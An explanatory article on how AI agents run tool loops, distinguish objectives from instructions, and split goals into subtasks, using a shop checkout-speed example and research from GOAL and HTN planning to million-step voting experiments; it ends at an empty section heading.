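# How AI Agents Split Goals into Subtasks and Delegate Them, and Why Acting on Outcomes Counts as Agency

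## What an AI agent is, and how an objective differs from an instruction

An AI agent is a software system that chooses an action, observes the result, and then chooses the next action. Most current agents make these choices using a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that takes in text and produces text. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent can also use tools. Suppose the owner of an online shop types this request: *bring the shop's checkout page from 900 ms to below 400 ms for 95% of visits, without touching prices or customer data*. An agent can time the page, read the code behind it, change a file, time the page again, and repeat these steps for hours without further input from the owner.

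Many builders of agents think an agent with a large job does better if it splits the job into parts and hands some of them to other agents. Many also think a system should be called an agent only if results, and not just a user's words, change what it does next. Both claims depend on what it means to give a system a goal. In ordinary speech, the shop owner's sentence could be called a "goal", "task", "order" or "request", but an order to do something is different from a standard for judging results.

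### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces limits. It first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. In Codex, the prompt describes the tools, lists the folders the agent may write to, names the folder it is working in and ends with the user's message. The model receives the prompt as tokens, the units of text (often a short word or a piece of a longer one) that models read and write.

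The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model for its next reply. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. Control then returns to the user.

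For the shop, the agent's first tool call might run a script that times 200 visits to the checkout page. The output, called an "observation", shows that slow visits spend most of their time waiting for the delivery firm's server to supply delivery dates. The agent's next tool call opens the file that contacts that server. If the timings had shown that oversized pictures were causing the delay, the agent would have opened a different file. Tidy Design's *What is an agent* defines an agent as a model in a harness that calls tools repeatedly, "deciding each next step from the last result". It adds that most agents have some tools that read the state of the world and others that change it, so they alternate between looking and acting.

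The model starts every call afresh, so all the information it needs about the task must be in the prompt, which grows with each step. The prompt must fit within the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account when it produces its next output. Bolin warns that a single turn may run to hundreds of tool calls and use up the window. Codex deals with this through compaction. Once the conversation passes a certain number of tokens, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what happened, so an observation from the third step may reach the three-hundredth only through that list.

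People used the word "agent" in widely different ways until recently, and outside engineering they still do. Bolin sometimes applies it to the harness alone, but it more commonly covers the model, harness and tools together. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, and in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) he settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) He included "to achieve a goal" because the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, since in some systems another model does.

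*Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows, which can also string model calls together. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in advance. For example, one call drafts a text, code passes the draft along, and another call translates it. In an agent, the model directs the process and decides which tool to use and when. If the shop owner bought a workflow that compresses pictures every night, it would do so whether or not the pictures were causing the problem.

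### From AutoGPT to standing goals

AutoGPT was one of the first programs to show this arrangement to a wide public. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a name and role for the agent, a main objective and up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT then broke the objective into smaller tasks and worked through them with web access and file storage, calling GPT-4 at every step. It drew enormous interest but often failed, typically by repeating a subtask it had already done. Developers attributed this to its poor record of its own past steps, while Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributed it to the finite context window. The repetition also cost money, because each call to GPT-4 was paid.

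The basic loop has changed little since then. Models have become better at using tools and recovering from errors, and the software around them has become more standardized. In 2023 OpenAI gave developers a fixed format for models to request tools, and in late 2024 Anthropic published a common protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data. Coding agents such as Codex followed.

Late in 2025, a cruder technique called "Ralph" spread among programmers. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*, the user writes a prompt that defines a goal, and has a plan drawn up in which each item has its own success criterion. A loop then takes one item at a time. When the agent stops, the loop checks whether the goal is achieved and, if it isn't, restarts the agent with an empty context window.

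The makers of coding agents then built the repetition into their products. According to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI shipped a /goal command in Codex on 30 April 2026 and made it generally available on 21 May. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command of the same name. With either command, the user states a condition once, and the harness keeps starting new turns until the condition holds or something else stops the run.

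Codex and Claude Code both guard against AutoGPT's old problem. If Codex takes a turn towards a goal without calling a tool, its harness doesn't start the next automatic turn. Claude Code stops the loop after several such turns in a row. These guards catch an agent that has stopped acting, but not one that runs the same useless command every turn. For that case, the user needs a token budget or a turn limit.

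### Acts and outcomes

Here is a list of commands that might do for the shop what its owner wants:

1. Compress the page's scripts and style sheets.
2. Shrink the product pictures in the basket to 200 pixels across.
3. Add an index to the stock table, so that the database can find a product without reading every row.
4. Load the chat window only after the rest of the page has appeared.
5. Remove the two tracking scripts that belong to last year's sales campaign.

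A competent engineer could write this list after a glance at the site, but it relies on a guess about why the page is slow. Suppose that on a slow visit, the page spends 550 of its 900 ms waiting for the delivery firm's server. The five commands can save at most the other 350 ms, so even if an agent carries them all out perfectly, the page will still take at least 550 ms and the owner won't have what she wanted. An agent working from her original request would find that delay when it first timed the page, and might store the delivery dates for ten minutes at a time, which isn't on the list.

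An instruction specifies what an agent should do or how to do it, and the agent can follow it regardless of the result. An objective ranks outcomes and leaves open how the agent reaches them. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* makes the same distinction between an ordinary prompt, which amounts to "do this next thing", and a goal, which amounts to "keep working until this outcome is true".

Let *h* be everything the agent has seen and done so far. For each *h*, an instruction defines a set *I*(*h*) of acts that comply with it, and the agent follows the instruction if every act it takes is in the set for that moment. For a simple command such as "compress the scripts", the set has one member, compressing the scripts. An inspector can check compliance from the record of acts alone.

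An objective assigns a value *V*(*o*) to each outcome *o*. To connect values with acts takes two further things. One is a policy π, a complete rule that gives an act for every history *h* the agent might meet. The other is *P*(*o* | π), the probability of each outcome if the agent acts by that rule. The expected value of a policy is then

*EV*(π) = Σ *P*(*o* | π) · *V*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

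and the agent that does best by the objective is the one whose policy makes this sum as large as possible. Give the shop's outcome the value 1 if 95% of visits come in below 400 ms, and 0 otherwise. If carrying out the five commands has a 30% chance of success and measuring before changing anything has a 70% chance, the expected values are 0.3 and 0.7, and the objective favours measuring. (The percentages are invented for the illustration.) The instruction to carry out the five commands favours the five commands, and would go on doing so if their chance of success fell to zero. No probability occurs anywhere in its definition.

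The formula defines what it would mean to do well, but no language-model agent calculates the sum. The model produces one step at a time from the text it is given. If "outcome" may include the whole history of what the agent did, then any instruction can be written as an objective by giving value 1 to every history in which the agent complied and 0 to the rest. Objectives therefore differ from instructions only when the description of the outcome leaves out the acts that led to it. "The page loads in under 400 ms" meets this condition, but adding "because the agent compressed the scripts" would break it.

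Programmers of agents used this distinction before language models existed. In GOAL, a programming language for agents that reason by logical rules, the programmer describes the state the agent should bring about without writing a procedure for reaching it. By default, a GOAL agent drops a goal only once it has achieved it. With the newer commands in Codex and Claude Code, a goal can also end because money runs out, the user cancels it, or the agent is stuck.

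### Stopping at good enough

An agent that took "make the checkout page as fast as possible" literally would never have a reason to stop, because 390 ms is better than 400 ms and 380 ms is better still. The economist Herbert Simon called the alternative satisficing, which means trying options in turn and stopping at the first that is good enough. If the agent's attempts lead to outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂, *o*₃, …, a satisficer with threshold τ stops at the first one for which *V*(*o*) ≥ τ, even if the next attempt would have done better.

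The owner's request sets such a threshold at 400 ms. The agent is done at 385 ms, which matters because each further change uses tokens and may break something. If the user gives no figure, the model has to choose one. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to Claude Code, recommends explicit success criteria so that the model doesn't have to decide what is "good enough", since that decision can end the work too early. Its example is a request to raise a home page's score on Lighthouse, an automated test of web pages, to 90 or above, and to stop after five tries. The five-try limit is a different kind of stopping rule, because an agent that stops at a score of 84 after its fifth try has run out of tries without reaching the goal. OpenAI's guide likewise states that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the goal.

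Some objectives have no obvious threshold. OpenAI's guide describes using Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about trading strategies learned by neural networks. An exact replay was impossible because the paper does not supply the random seeds or the original training data paths. So the goal was to produce the strongest reproduction that the available materials allowed, with a report separating exact results from approximate and blocked ones. This goal ranks outcomes without setting a minimum for success. The agent stopped at a partial reproduction because the available evidence did not support a fuller one.

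Even with a sharp threshold, an agent must decide how much evidence it needs that the threshold has been met. If the timing script measures 200 visits, the slowest 5% are only ten visits, and chance delays in a few of them can move the result across 400 ms. A single reading of 395 ms is therefore weak grounds for stopping. An agent that wanted the greatest possible certainty would keep measuring indefinitely, so a sensible one needs a second threshold for how confident it must be before it stops. Like most users, the shop owner didn't specify one.

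### Hard cases

A compiler translates a program written by a person into instructions for a processor. Many sequences of processor instructions would do the same job, and an optimising compiler chooses among them by estimating their speed. But it ordinarily gets no information about how the translated program runs, so if the program turns out to be slow, the next translation will be the same. The source code is an instruction to the compiler, and a correct translation complies with it even if running the program has harmful results. Some compilers do use measurements from an earlier run to adjust the translation, so outcomes can affect their choices in this limited way.

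Leaving the method open does not by itself call for an agent. A database query such as "All orders above £100 from March, newest first" looks like an objective by the definition above, because it describes a result and leaves the method to the software. But there is no doubt that the method will work, because the database's procedures yield the right answer by construction. The database picks one that it estimates will take little computation, and it doesn't need to look at the answer and try something else. An agent is useful where nobody can say beforehand which acts will bring the outcome about. Willison similarly advises setting up a loop when the task has clear success criteria and finding a good solution is likely to involve some tedious trial and error.

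"Keep trying until the tests pass" is grammatically an instruction to perform an act, trying, until an outcome is reached. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly.) A three-line script can follow it by running the same command until the tests happen to succeed. The outcome determines when the script stops, but not what it tries next. An agent given the same instruction reads the error message from the failed test and changes its next attempt accordingly. Ralph is somewhere between the two. Within each attempt the agent responds to results, but the next attempt begins with an empty context window, and only what the last one left in the files carries over. The behaviour therefore depends more on the system that receives the instruction than on the wording.

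Some instructions leave their purpose unstated. OpenAI's guide gives "Fix the failing checkout test" as an example of a goal that may be too narrow, because the fault may lie in other software that the checkout depends on. Someone who gives that instruction almost certainly wants a working checkout, but a reader who takes it literally may spend hours in the checkout code instead of looking beyond it. The guide recommends a version that describes the result, in which the checkout tests pass and the behaviour other programs rely on is unchanged.

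OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, says models should respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. When an instruction leaves details open, as instructions to agents usually do, the model should fill them in while keeping side effects under control. To do that, it has to work out what the instruction was meant to achieve. An agent following any but the most mechanical instructions therefore forms some view of the intended outcome, and that view can be wrong.

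### What a request to an agent contains

In the owner's sentence about the checkout page, "below 400 ms for 95% of visits" ranks outcomes, while "without touching prices or customer data" restricts acts. An inspector could check compliance with the restriction without timing anything. In the notation above, the agent looks for the best policy among those that comply with the restriction. Suppose the agent overwrites the price table during a test and restores it a minute later. It has broken the rule against touching prices, though this would have been acceptable if the owner had asked only that prices be the same at the end.

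OpenAI's guide lists six things that a strong goal defines. Applied to the shop, they come out like this:

| Part of the goal | For the checkout page | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 95% of visits load in under 400 ms | The result |
| Verification surface | The timing script, run on 200 visits | What counts as evidence of the result |
| Constraints | Existing tests still pass; no changes to prices or customer data | Partly the result, partly the agent's acts |
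| Boundaries | Edit only the checkout code | The agent's acts |
| Iteration policy | After each attempt, record the change and the new timing, then choose the next attempt | The agent's acts |
| Blocked stop condition | If the timing script cannot run, stop and report why | The agent's acts |

Half of the rows in OpenAI's own model of how to give an agent a goal are instructions. The phrase "agents act on outcomes rather than instructions" accurately describes how the agent picks its steps within the limits set for it, but given those rows, it cannot mean that the agent has no instructions. Nobody told the agent to store the delivery dates. It chose that step because of the timings and because no rule forbade it.

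The phrase also doesn't mean that agents choose their own ends. The shop owner wanted a faster page, and the agent got that goal from her. In Codex, according to OpenAI's guide, the model can start a goal and can mark one complete when the evidence supports it, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one. A model can therefore turn a loosely worded request into a standing objective for the rest of the conversation, but it still does so to serve somebody's request. The commentary on the Model Spec states that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously.

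Many requests don't need a goal. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises against using one for a one-line edit or a question with a single answer. It also advises against goals like "Make this better", which give the agent no way to tell when it has finished. Its starter template has separate blanks for the objective and a "verifiable end state", because the two can differ. A shop's objective might be "a checkout that customers don't abandon", with a time of 400 ms as a stand-in that a script can measure.

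### Where the objective sits

The most visible place for an objective is the user's prompt. In an ordinary conversation, that prompt becomes one message among hundreds, and compaction may shorten it with the rest. Codex's goal command avoids this by storing the objective separately in the conversation's saved state. Whenever the harness starts another turn on its own, it directs the model back to that objective.

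An objective can also come from text that the user didn't write and may never see. Codex labels each item in a prompt with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The company that runs the shop's software could put "keep every page under one second" in a developer message, where it would apply to every conversation and take priority over what the shop owner types. People often call such standing text the system prompt, whether it has the system or developer role.

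A third location is an automated check outside the model that does the work. According to Anthropic's documentation for the /goal command in Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn, and the working model receives the second model's reason as guidance. The run therefore doesn't end just because the working model judges the job finished. In Codex, the working model marks the goal complete itself, but it must first check its progress against test results, files and other evidence.

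Claude Code has the advantage of using a second model, which didn't do the work, to judge the result, but this model runs no commands and opens no files. It receives only what the working model has brought into the conversation. If the agent timed the wrong page and reported 380 ms, the second model would have little evidence for disputing that figure. A user who wants a firmer check can attach a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop, and the script can time the page itself.

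The last place is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. By the time the shop owner uses the agent, the scoring is over and no text in the context window records it, but its effects remain in the model. Those effects may differ from what the trainers intended. OpenAI's commentary on the Model Spec says that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. The owner can read her own prompt, and an engineer can read the developer message and the script, but they have to infer any aims left by training mainly from the model's behaviour.

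## Breaking a goal into subtasks

The shop owner told her agent to make the checkout page load in under 400 ms and let it choose the method. No single tool call can do that, so the agent has to split the task into smaller ones that it can carry out. Researchers call this decomposition, and they wrote programs that did it decades before large language models existed.

### What a decomposition contains

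A decomposition consists of subtasks *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, the dependencies among them, and a rule for combining their results. One subtask depends on another if it can't start until the other has produced its result. The combining rule may be trivial, as when each subtask is to translate one chapter of a book and the rule is to put the chapters in order. When the subtasks are changes to the same program, somebody has to merge them, and the merged program may fail even though each change worked alone.

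For the checkout page, the agent might split the 400 ms into two budgets, 100 ms for fetching delivery dates and 300 ms for everything else. This gives six subtasks:

1. Time 200 visits and record where the time goes.
2. Bring the fetching of delivery dates below 100 ms.
3. Bring everything else below 300 ms.
4. Merge the two sets of changes.
5. Run the existing tests.
6. Time another 200 visits.

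The plan can be drawn with a box for each subtask and an arrow for each dependency. Arrows run from the first timing to each speed-up, from each speed-up to the merge, from the merge to the tests, and from the tests to the second timing. No arrow joins the two speed-ups, so the agent can do them in either order, or two agents can do them at once. The arrows must never form a circle, because no subtask on the circle could start. The longest chain passes through five of the six boxes, so doing the speed-ups at the same time saves only the time the shorter one takes.

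A good decomposition covers the task, which means that if every subtask succeeds by its own standard, the combined result succeeds too. The budgets of 100 ms and 300 ms add up to the owner's 400 ms limit, but they don't guarantee her result if each part stays within its budget on only 95% of visits. The 5% of visits with slow delivery dates and the 5% that are slow for other reasons may be different visits, so only 90% of visits are sure to load in under 400 ms. Both speed-ups can therefore meet their targets without giving the owner the 95% she asked for. To guarantee that, each part would have to stay within its budget on 97.5% of visits.

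The subtasks should also have little effect on each other. If both speed-ups need changes to the same file, each change may be correct only if the other hasn't been made. Each subtask should also have its own check. A timing script can test whether delivery dates arrive within 100 ms. "Understand the checkout code" has no comparable check, so the agent will discover any misunderstanding later, during another subtask, and have to trace it back.

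These conditions can conflict. Smaller parts are usually easier to check, but splitting a task into more parts creates more dependencies between them.

### Earlier programs that split tasks

Newell and Simon (1958) presented one of the first such programs, the General Problem Solver, in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. They built it with J. C. Shaw. The program uses means-ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can take the action at once, it does so and compares again. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same procedure to it.

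Newell and Simon later illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance. A car reduces distance, but his needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to telephone to tell the staff he needs one. He identifies the phone call as a subtask by working backwards from the goal of getting his son to school.

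The method depends on the table. In the shop's case the difference is 500 ms of loading time, and dozens of actions reduce loading time on some pages. The agent can't learn from a general table that this page is waiting for a delivery firm's server.

Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) instead break tasks down using recipes called methods. *HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) says that most practical planning systems of the previous fifteen years had used HTNs. A primitive task, such as turning on a switch, takes one action, while a compound task, such as building a house, takes several. Each method is for one compound task and gives a partial plan, with subtasks and some constraints on their order. The planner chooses a method for a compound task and replaces the task with the method's subtasks. According to *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, it repeats this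 until every task is primitive and the system can execute the resulting plan.

The lecture slides *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018) give three methods for the task of travelling from *x* to *y*. The first is to walk. The second is to call a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver. The third is to buy a plane ticket, travel to the airport, fly, and travel on from the other airport. The third method includes two shorter travel tasks, so the planner has to choose a method for each, and may choose a taxi for one and walking for the other. The planner still has to search among the methods because the task alone doesn't determine which one will work.

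*Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), by the same three researchers, gives an HTN algorithm and proves it sound (every plan it returns is a solution according to the methods) and complete (it finds a solution if the methods allow one). But no algorithm can always determine in finite time that there is no solution, partly because methods can contain one another without end. The proof also assumes that the methods, which a person wrote, are right. If the method for building a house leaves out the roof, a sound planner's plans will leave it out too.

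Reinforcement learning has its own notion of a subtask, the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, introduced options as a way to plan with actions that last for some time, and gave picking up an object and going to lunch as examples. An option is a triple (*I*, π, β):

- *I* is the set of states in which the option can start.
- π is the policy that chooses each action while the option runs.
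- β gives, for each state the system reaches, the probability that the option stops there.

In an option for opening a door, *I* contains every state with a closed door within reach, π controls the reaching, grasping and turning, and β equals 1 once the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can treat both the same way. Because π chooses each action based on the current state, an option can adjust to a stiff handle, which a fixed list of movements can't.

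A more general version allows the termination condition β to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The agent could then treat "bring delivery dates below 100 ms" as an option that starts once the first timings exist and stops when the dates arrive fast enough or after ten failed attempts. HTN methods break a task into its parts, and options add an explicit rule for when to stop working on a task.

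### Subgoals that undo each other

A decomposition can cover a whole task and still fail, as a puzzle with toy blocks shows. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

The goal has two obvious subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and C starts on top of A. If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on top of A, and then has to take B off to get at A. In either order, the planner must undo the first subgoal to achieve the second.

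The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move is part of the subgoal "A on B", since it frees A, but the planner then has to complete "B on C" before it can finish "A on B". Planners that finished one subgoal before starting the next failed on this puzzle, which is known as the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s.

Subgoals can also conflict in software. An agent can speed up a page by storing delivery dates for ten minutes, but an existing test may require fresh dates. If the agent fixes the test failure by fetching the dates on every visit, the page is slow again. The agent has to work on both subgoals together to find a change that keeps the page fast and passes the test.

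Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* describes the systems in which separation does work. He called them nearly decomposable. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms take far longer to do so. If *x*ᵢ is the temperature of cubicle *i*, its rate of change has the form

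d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + ε Σ *b*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ),

where the first sum covers cubicles in the same room, the second covers cubicles in other rooms, and ε is a small number. Over periods much shorter than 1/ε, the second sum hardly matters and an engineer can study each room alone. Over longer periods it does matter, but then the engineer needs only the average temperature of each of the other rooms.

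A practical test of a proposed split is whether a summary of one subtask is enough for working on the other. The agent speeding up the delivery dates needs to know only how many milliseconds the rest of the work leaves for it. If it needed to know every line of code that the other speed-up had changed, the split would be in the wrong place. In the blocks puzzle, both subgoals depend on the position of B and on which blocks are clear, so no summary of one is enough for working on the other.

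### Splitting by step, by subgoal or by role

Splitting a goal by step makes each subtask an instruction, such as "open this file", "add this line" or "restart the server". This suits work in which people already know that the steps lead to the result.

"Delivery dates arrive within 100 ms" is a subgoal with a success condition. It leaves the method open and provides a way to check the result, so this kind of split suits work whose method is uncertain. Such subgoals take more effort to write, because somebody has to find a condition for each part and make sure the conditions together cover the task.

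One way to split a goal is by role, assigning parts of the work to, for example, a database engineer, a designer and a tester. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DIG to Heal* that many multi-agent language-model systems fix the roles and the division of work in advance because unstructured collaboration often fails, and that such designs tend to suit only one field. A role describes what an agent should pay attention to, but not when its work is finished. The delivery firm's slow server is part of neither the database nor the page design, so a plan with those roles could easily leave it unassigned. Roles become useful in a plan when each has a subgoal, and they then mainly determine who does what, which is delegation.

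### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. With 100 steps and a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If the agent runs a perfect check after every step and can retry once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All 100 steps then succeed with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. On average, the agent needs only one retry in the whole task. The result depends heavily on the quality of the check, however. If it misses half of the wrong results, the chance of success falls to about 60%.

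In a parable from Simon's essay, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus completes a watch in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts, while Hora completes about nine in ten of his units. Hora has to assemble 111 units for each watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Similarly, an agent that checks each subtask before moving on only has to redo the one that failed, provided it can undo the failed attempt. It can't do this if, for example, it has emailed the wrong price to every customer.

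All these figures assume that errors are independent. The chance of an error has to be the same at every step, whatever happened before, and a retry has to be as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and work out how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

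A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. On a test of one-step questions, the two models' scores would differ by less than one percentage point. This is the illusion the title refers to, since progress that looks slight on short tests can multiply the length of the tasks a model can complete.

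### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the assumptions hold. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so a model could fail only in execution.

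Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first step, and they had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks. But when they had to answer without first working anything out in writing, even Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of getting every update right by turn 15, and its accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

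One possible cause was the growing length of the text in the context window, and the other was the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose. Very large models lost almost no accuracy because of length, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest it comes from training models to produce a likely continuation of a text, because a wrong total is a likely continuation of a list of wrong totals.

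But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 with a record full of errors as with a clean one. Self-conditioning is therefore a weaker argument against long runs now that thinking models are common, though it may still occur in messier work. The researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. That estimate depends on their reading of each case, and they didn't change the record in those tests to check for the effect.

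Asking a model to recheck its total at every turn did not reliably fix the problem. The Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns worked better. The earlier turns could be left out because the running total contains everything the model needs from them, much as one average temperature represents a whole room in Simon's building.

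### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task into the smallest possible subtasks. The task is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

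Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that follows. The model sees no other history. MAKER collects several answers to the same question and accepts one when it is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since such answers often came from confused reasoning. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

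1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The chance of completing all *n* moves is this number to the power *n*. If *p* = 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need very many votes per step.

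The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't generate reasoning before answering, and required a lead of three votes to accept a move. The system made every move correctly. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, and one took 18 rounds.

Voting works because the subtasks are small. Correct answers to "what is the next move?" are identical, so the software can count them. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, one wrong move would make the whole series wrong, so few answers would be correct. According to the paper's cost formula, with *p* = 0.99, making 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of solving the whole puzzle, and making 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

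For voting to work, errors also have to differ from one answer to the next. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of decomposition on a puzzle where errors recur. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of *n* coloured pieces change places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves were easy for the models, but in puzzles with *n* = 12 or more, o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, got some moves wrong more than half the time. Voting on those moves makes the right move even less likely to be chosen. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to 23%.

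Asking the model for one move per call failed beyond *n* = 11, a puzzle that takes only 143 moves. The number of steps is therefore a poor predictor of whether this method will work. A single step that the model reliably gets wrong is enough to make it fail. Each call gives the model only the current position, so it can't detect an earlier mistake and go back.

Pushkin and Abbé improved the results somewhat by having the model plan further ahead when its answers to a move disagree. The model plans eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes the vote over what those plans contain. Planning ahead gives the model a chance to correct a wrong move, which often causes trouble a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini could solve larger puzzles, up to *n* = 13. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it made as many moves as it could per call,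 then restarted from the new position, than when it made one move per call. The smallest subtasks therefore aren't always best, and the best size depends on the model as well as the task.

### Finding the subtasks

In all three experiments, the researchers had already broken the goal into subtasks. Meyerson and colleagues, who wanted to study execution alone, put the strategy into every prompt and explicitly assumed that the definition of a step was given in advance. In HTN terms, they had already chosen the method and left the model a million primitive tasks. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what agents do, based on descriptions in research papers. It likewise distinguishes planning from execution, putting breaking a task into subgoals under the first and carrying out a plan under the second.

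The models could probably have supplied the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi themselves, since Meyerson and colleagues chose the one that models most often suggest when given none. But the puzzle is famous and its solution is known, so a model that can recall the solution hasn't shown that it can divide a task nobody has divided before.

The shop's agent has no such recipe. The number of steps isn't known in advance, and the steps differ in kind, so one value of *p* won't describe them. Nobody has a list of right answers from which to estimate *p* either. Two sensible proposals for speeding up the page will rarely match word for word, so software can't count votes for them as it does for moves.

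Careful execution also can't make up for a bad decomposition. Leaving aside lucky successes, the chance of success is the chance that the decomposition covers the task multiplied by the chance that every step then succeeds. An agent that finds a decomposition covering the task 70% of the time will therefore succeed at most 70% of the time, even with flawless execution. The list of five commands for the checkout page didn't cover the task, so the agent would have failed even if it had used a vote to choose every keystroke.

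Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at the harder problem with a more general version of their system. Some agents propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results. Other agents vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each simpler task until the pieces are small enough to solve. They tried it on multiplying large numbers and called the results promising. But long multiplication also has a textbook breakdown, and a calculator can check the answer. An agent working on the checkout page may have no real evidence that it has divided the work badly until it gets a disappointing timing halfway through, when it can still revise the plan.

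## Revising the subtasks while the work goes on

A disappointing timing halfway through the work on the checkout page is useful only if the agent can change its subtasks in response. In dynamic decomposition, the agent creates or revises subtasks as it works, based on the results so far. In static decomposition, it lists all the subtasks before starting the first one and doesn't change them.

A fixed workflow is an extreme static case, because a programmer wrote the list of subtasks before anyone supplied a task. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes surveys of research papers in four stages. One agent searches for papers, a second groups them by topic, a third writes the survey, and a fourth grades it. Every survey goes through the same stages, though the papers affect what happens within a stage. For example, the grouping agent tries 5 to 15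 groups and keeps the number that separates the papers best.

Between this and full freedom, a designer can leave four decisions to run time:

- whether to split the task at all;
- which subtasks to split it into;
- in what order to do them;
- when to abandon the plan.

An agent may be free to make some of these decisions and not others. For example, it could choose its own subtasks for the checkout page but then have to carry out every one, even after the first timing shows that half are pointless.

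### From planning first to planning along the way

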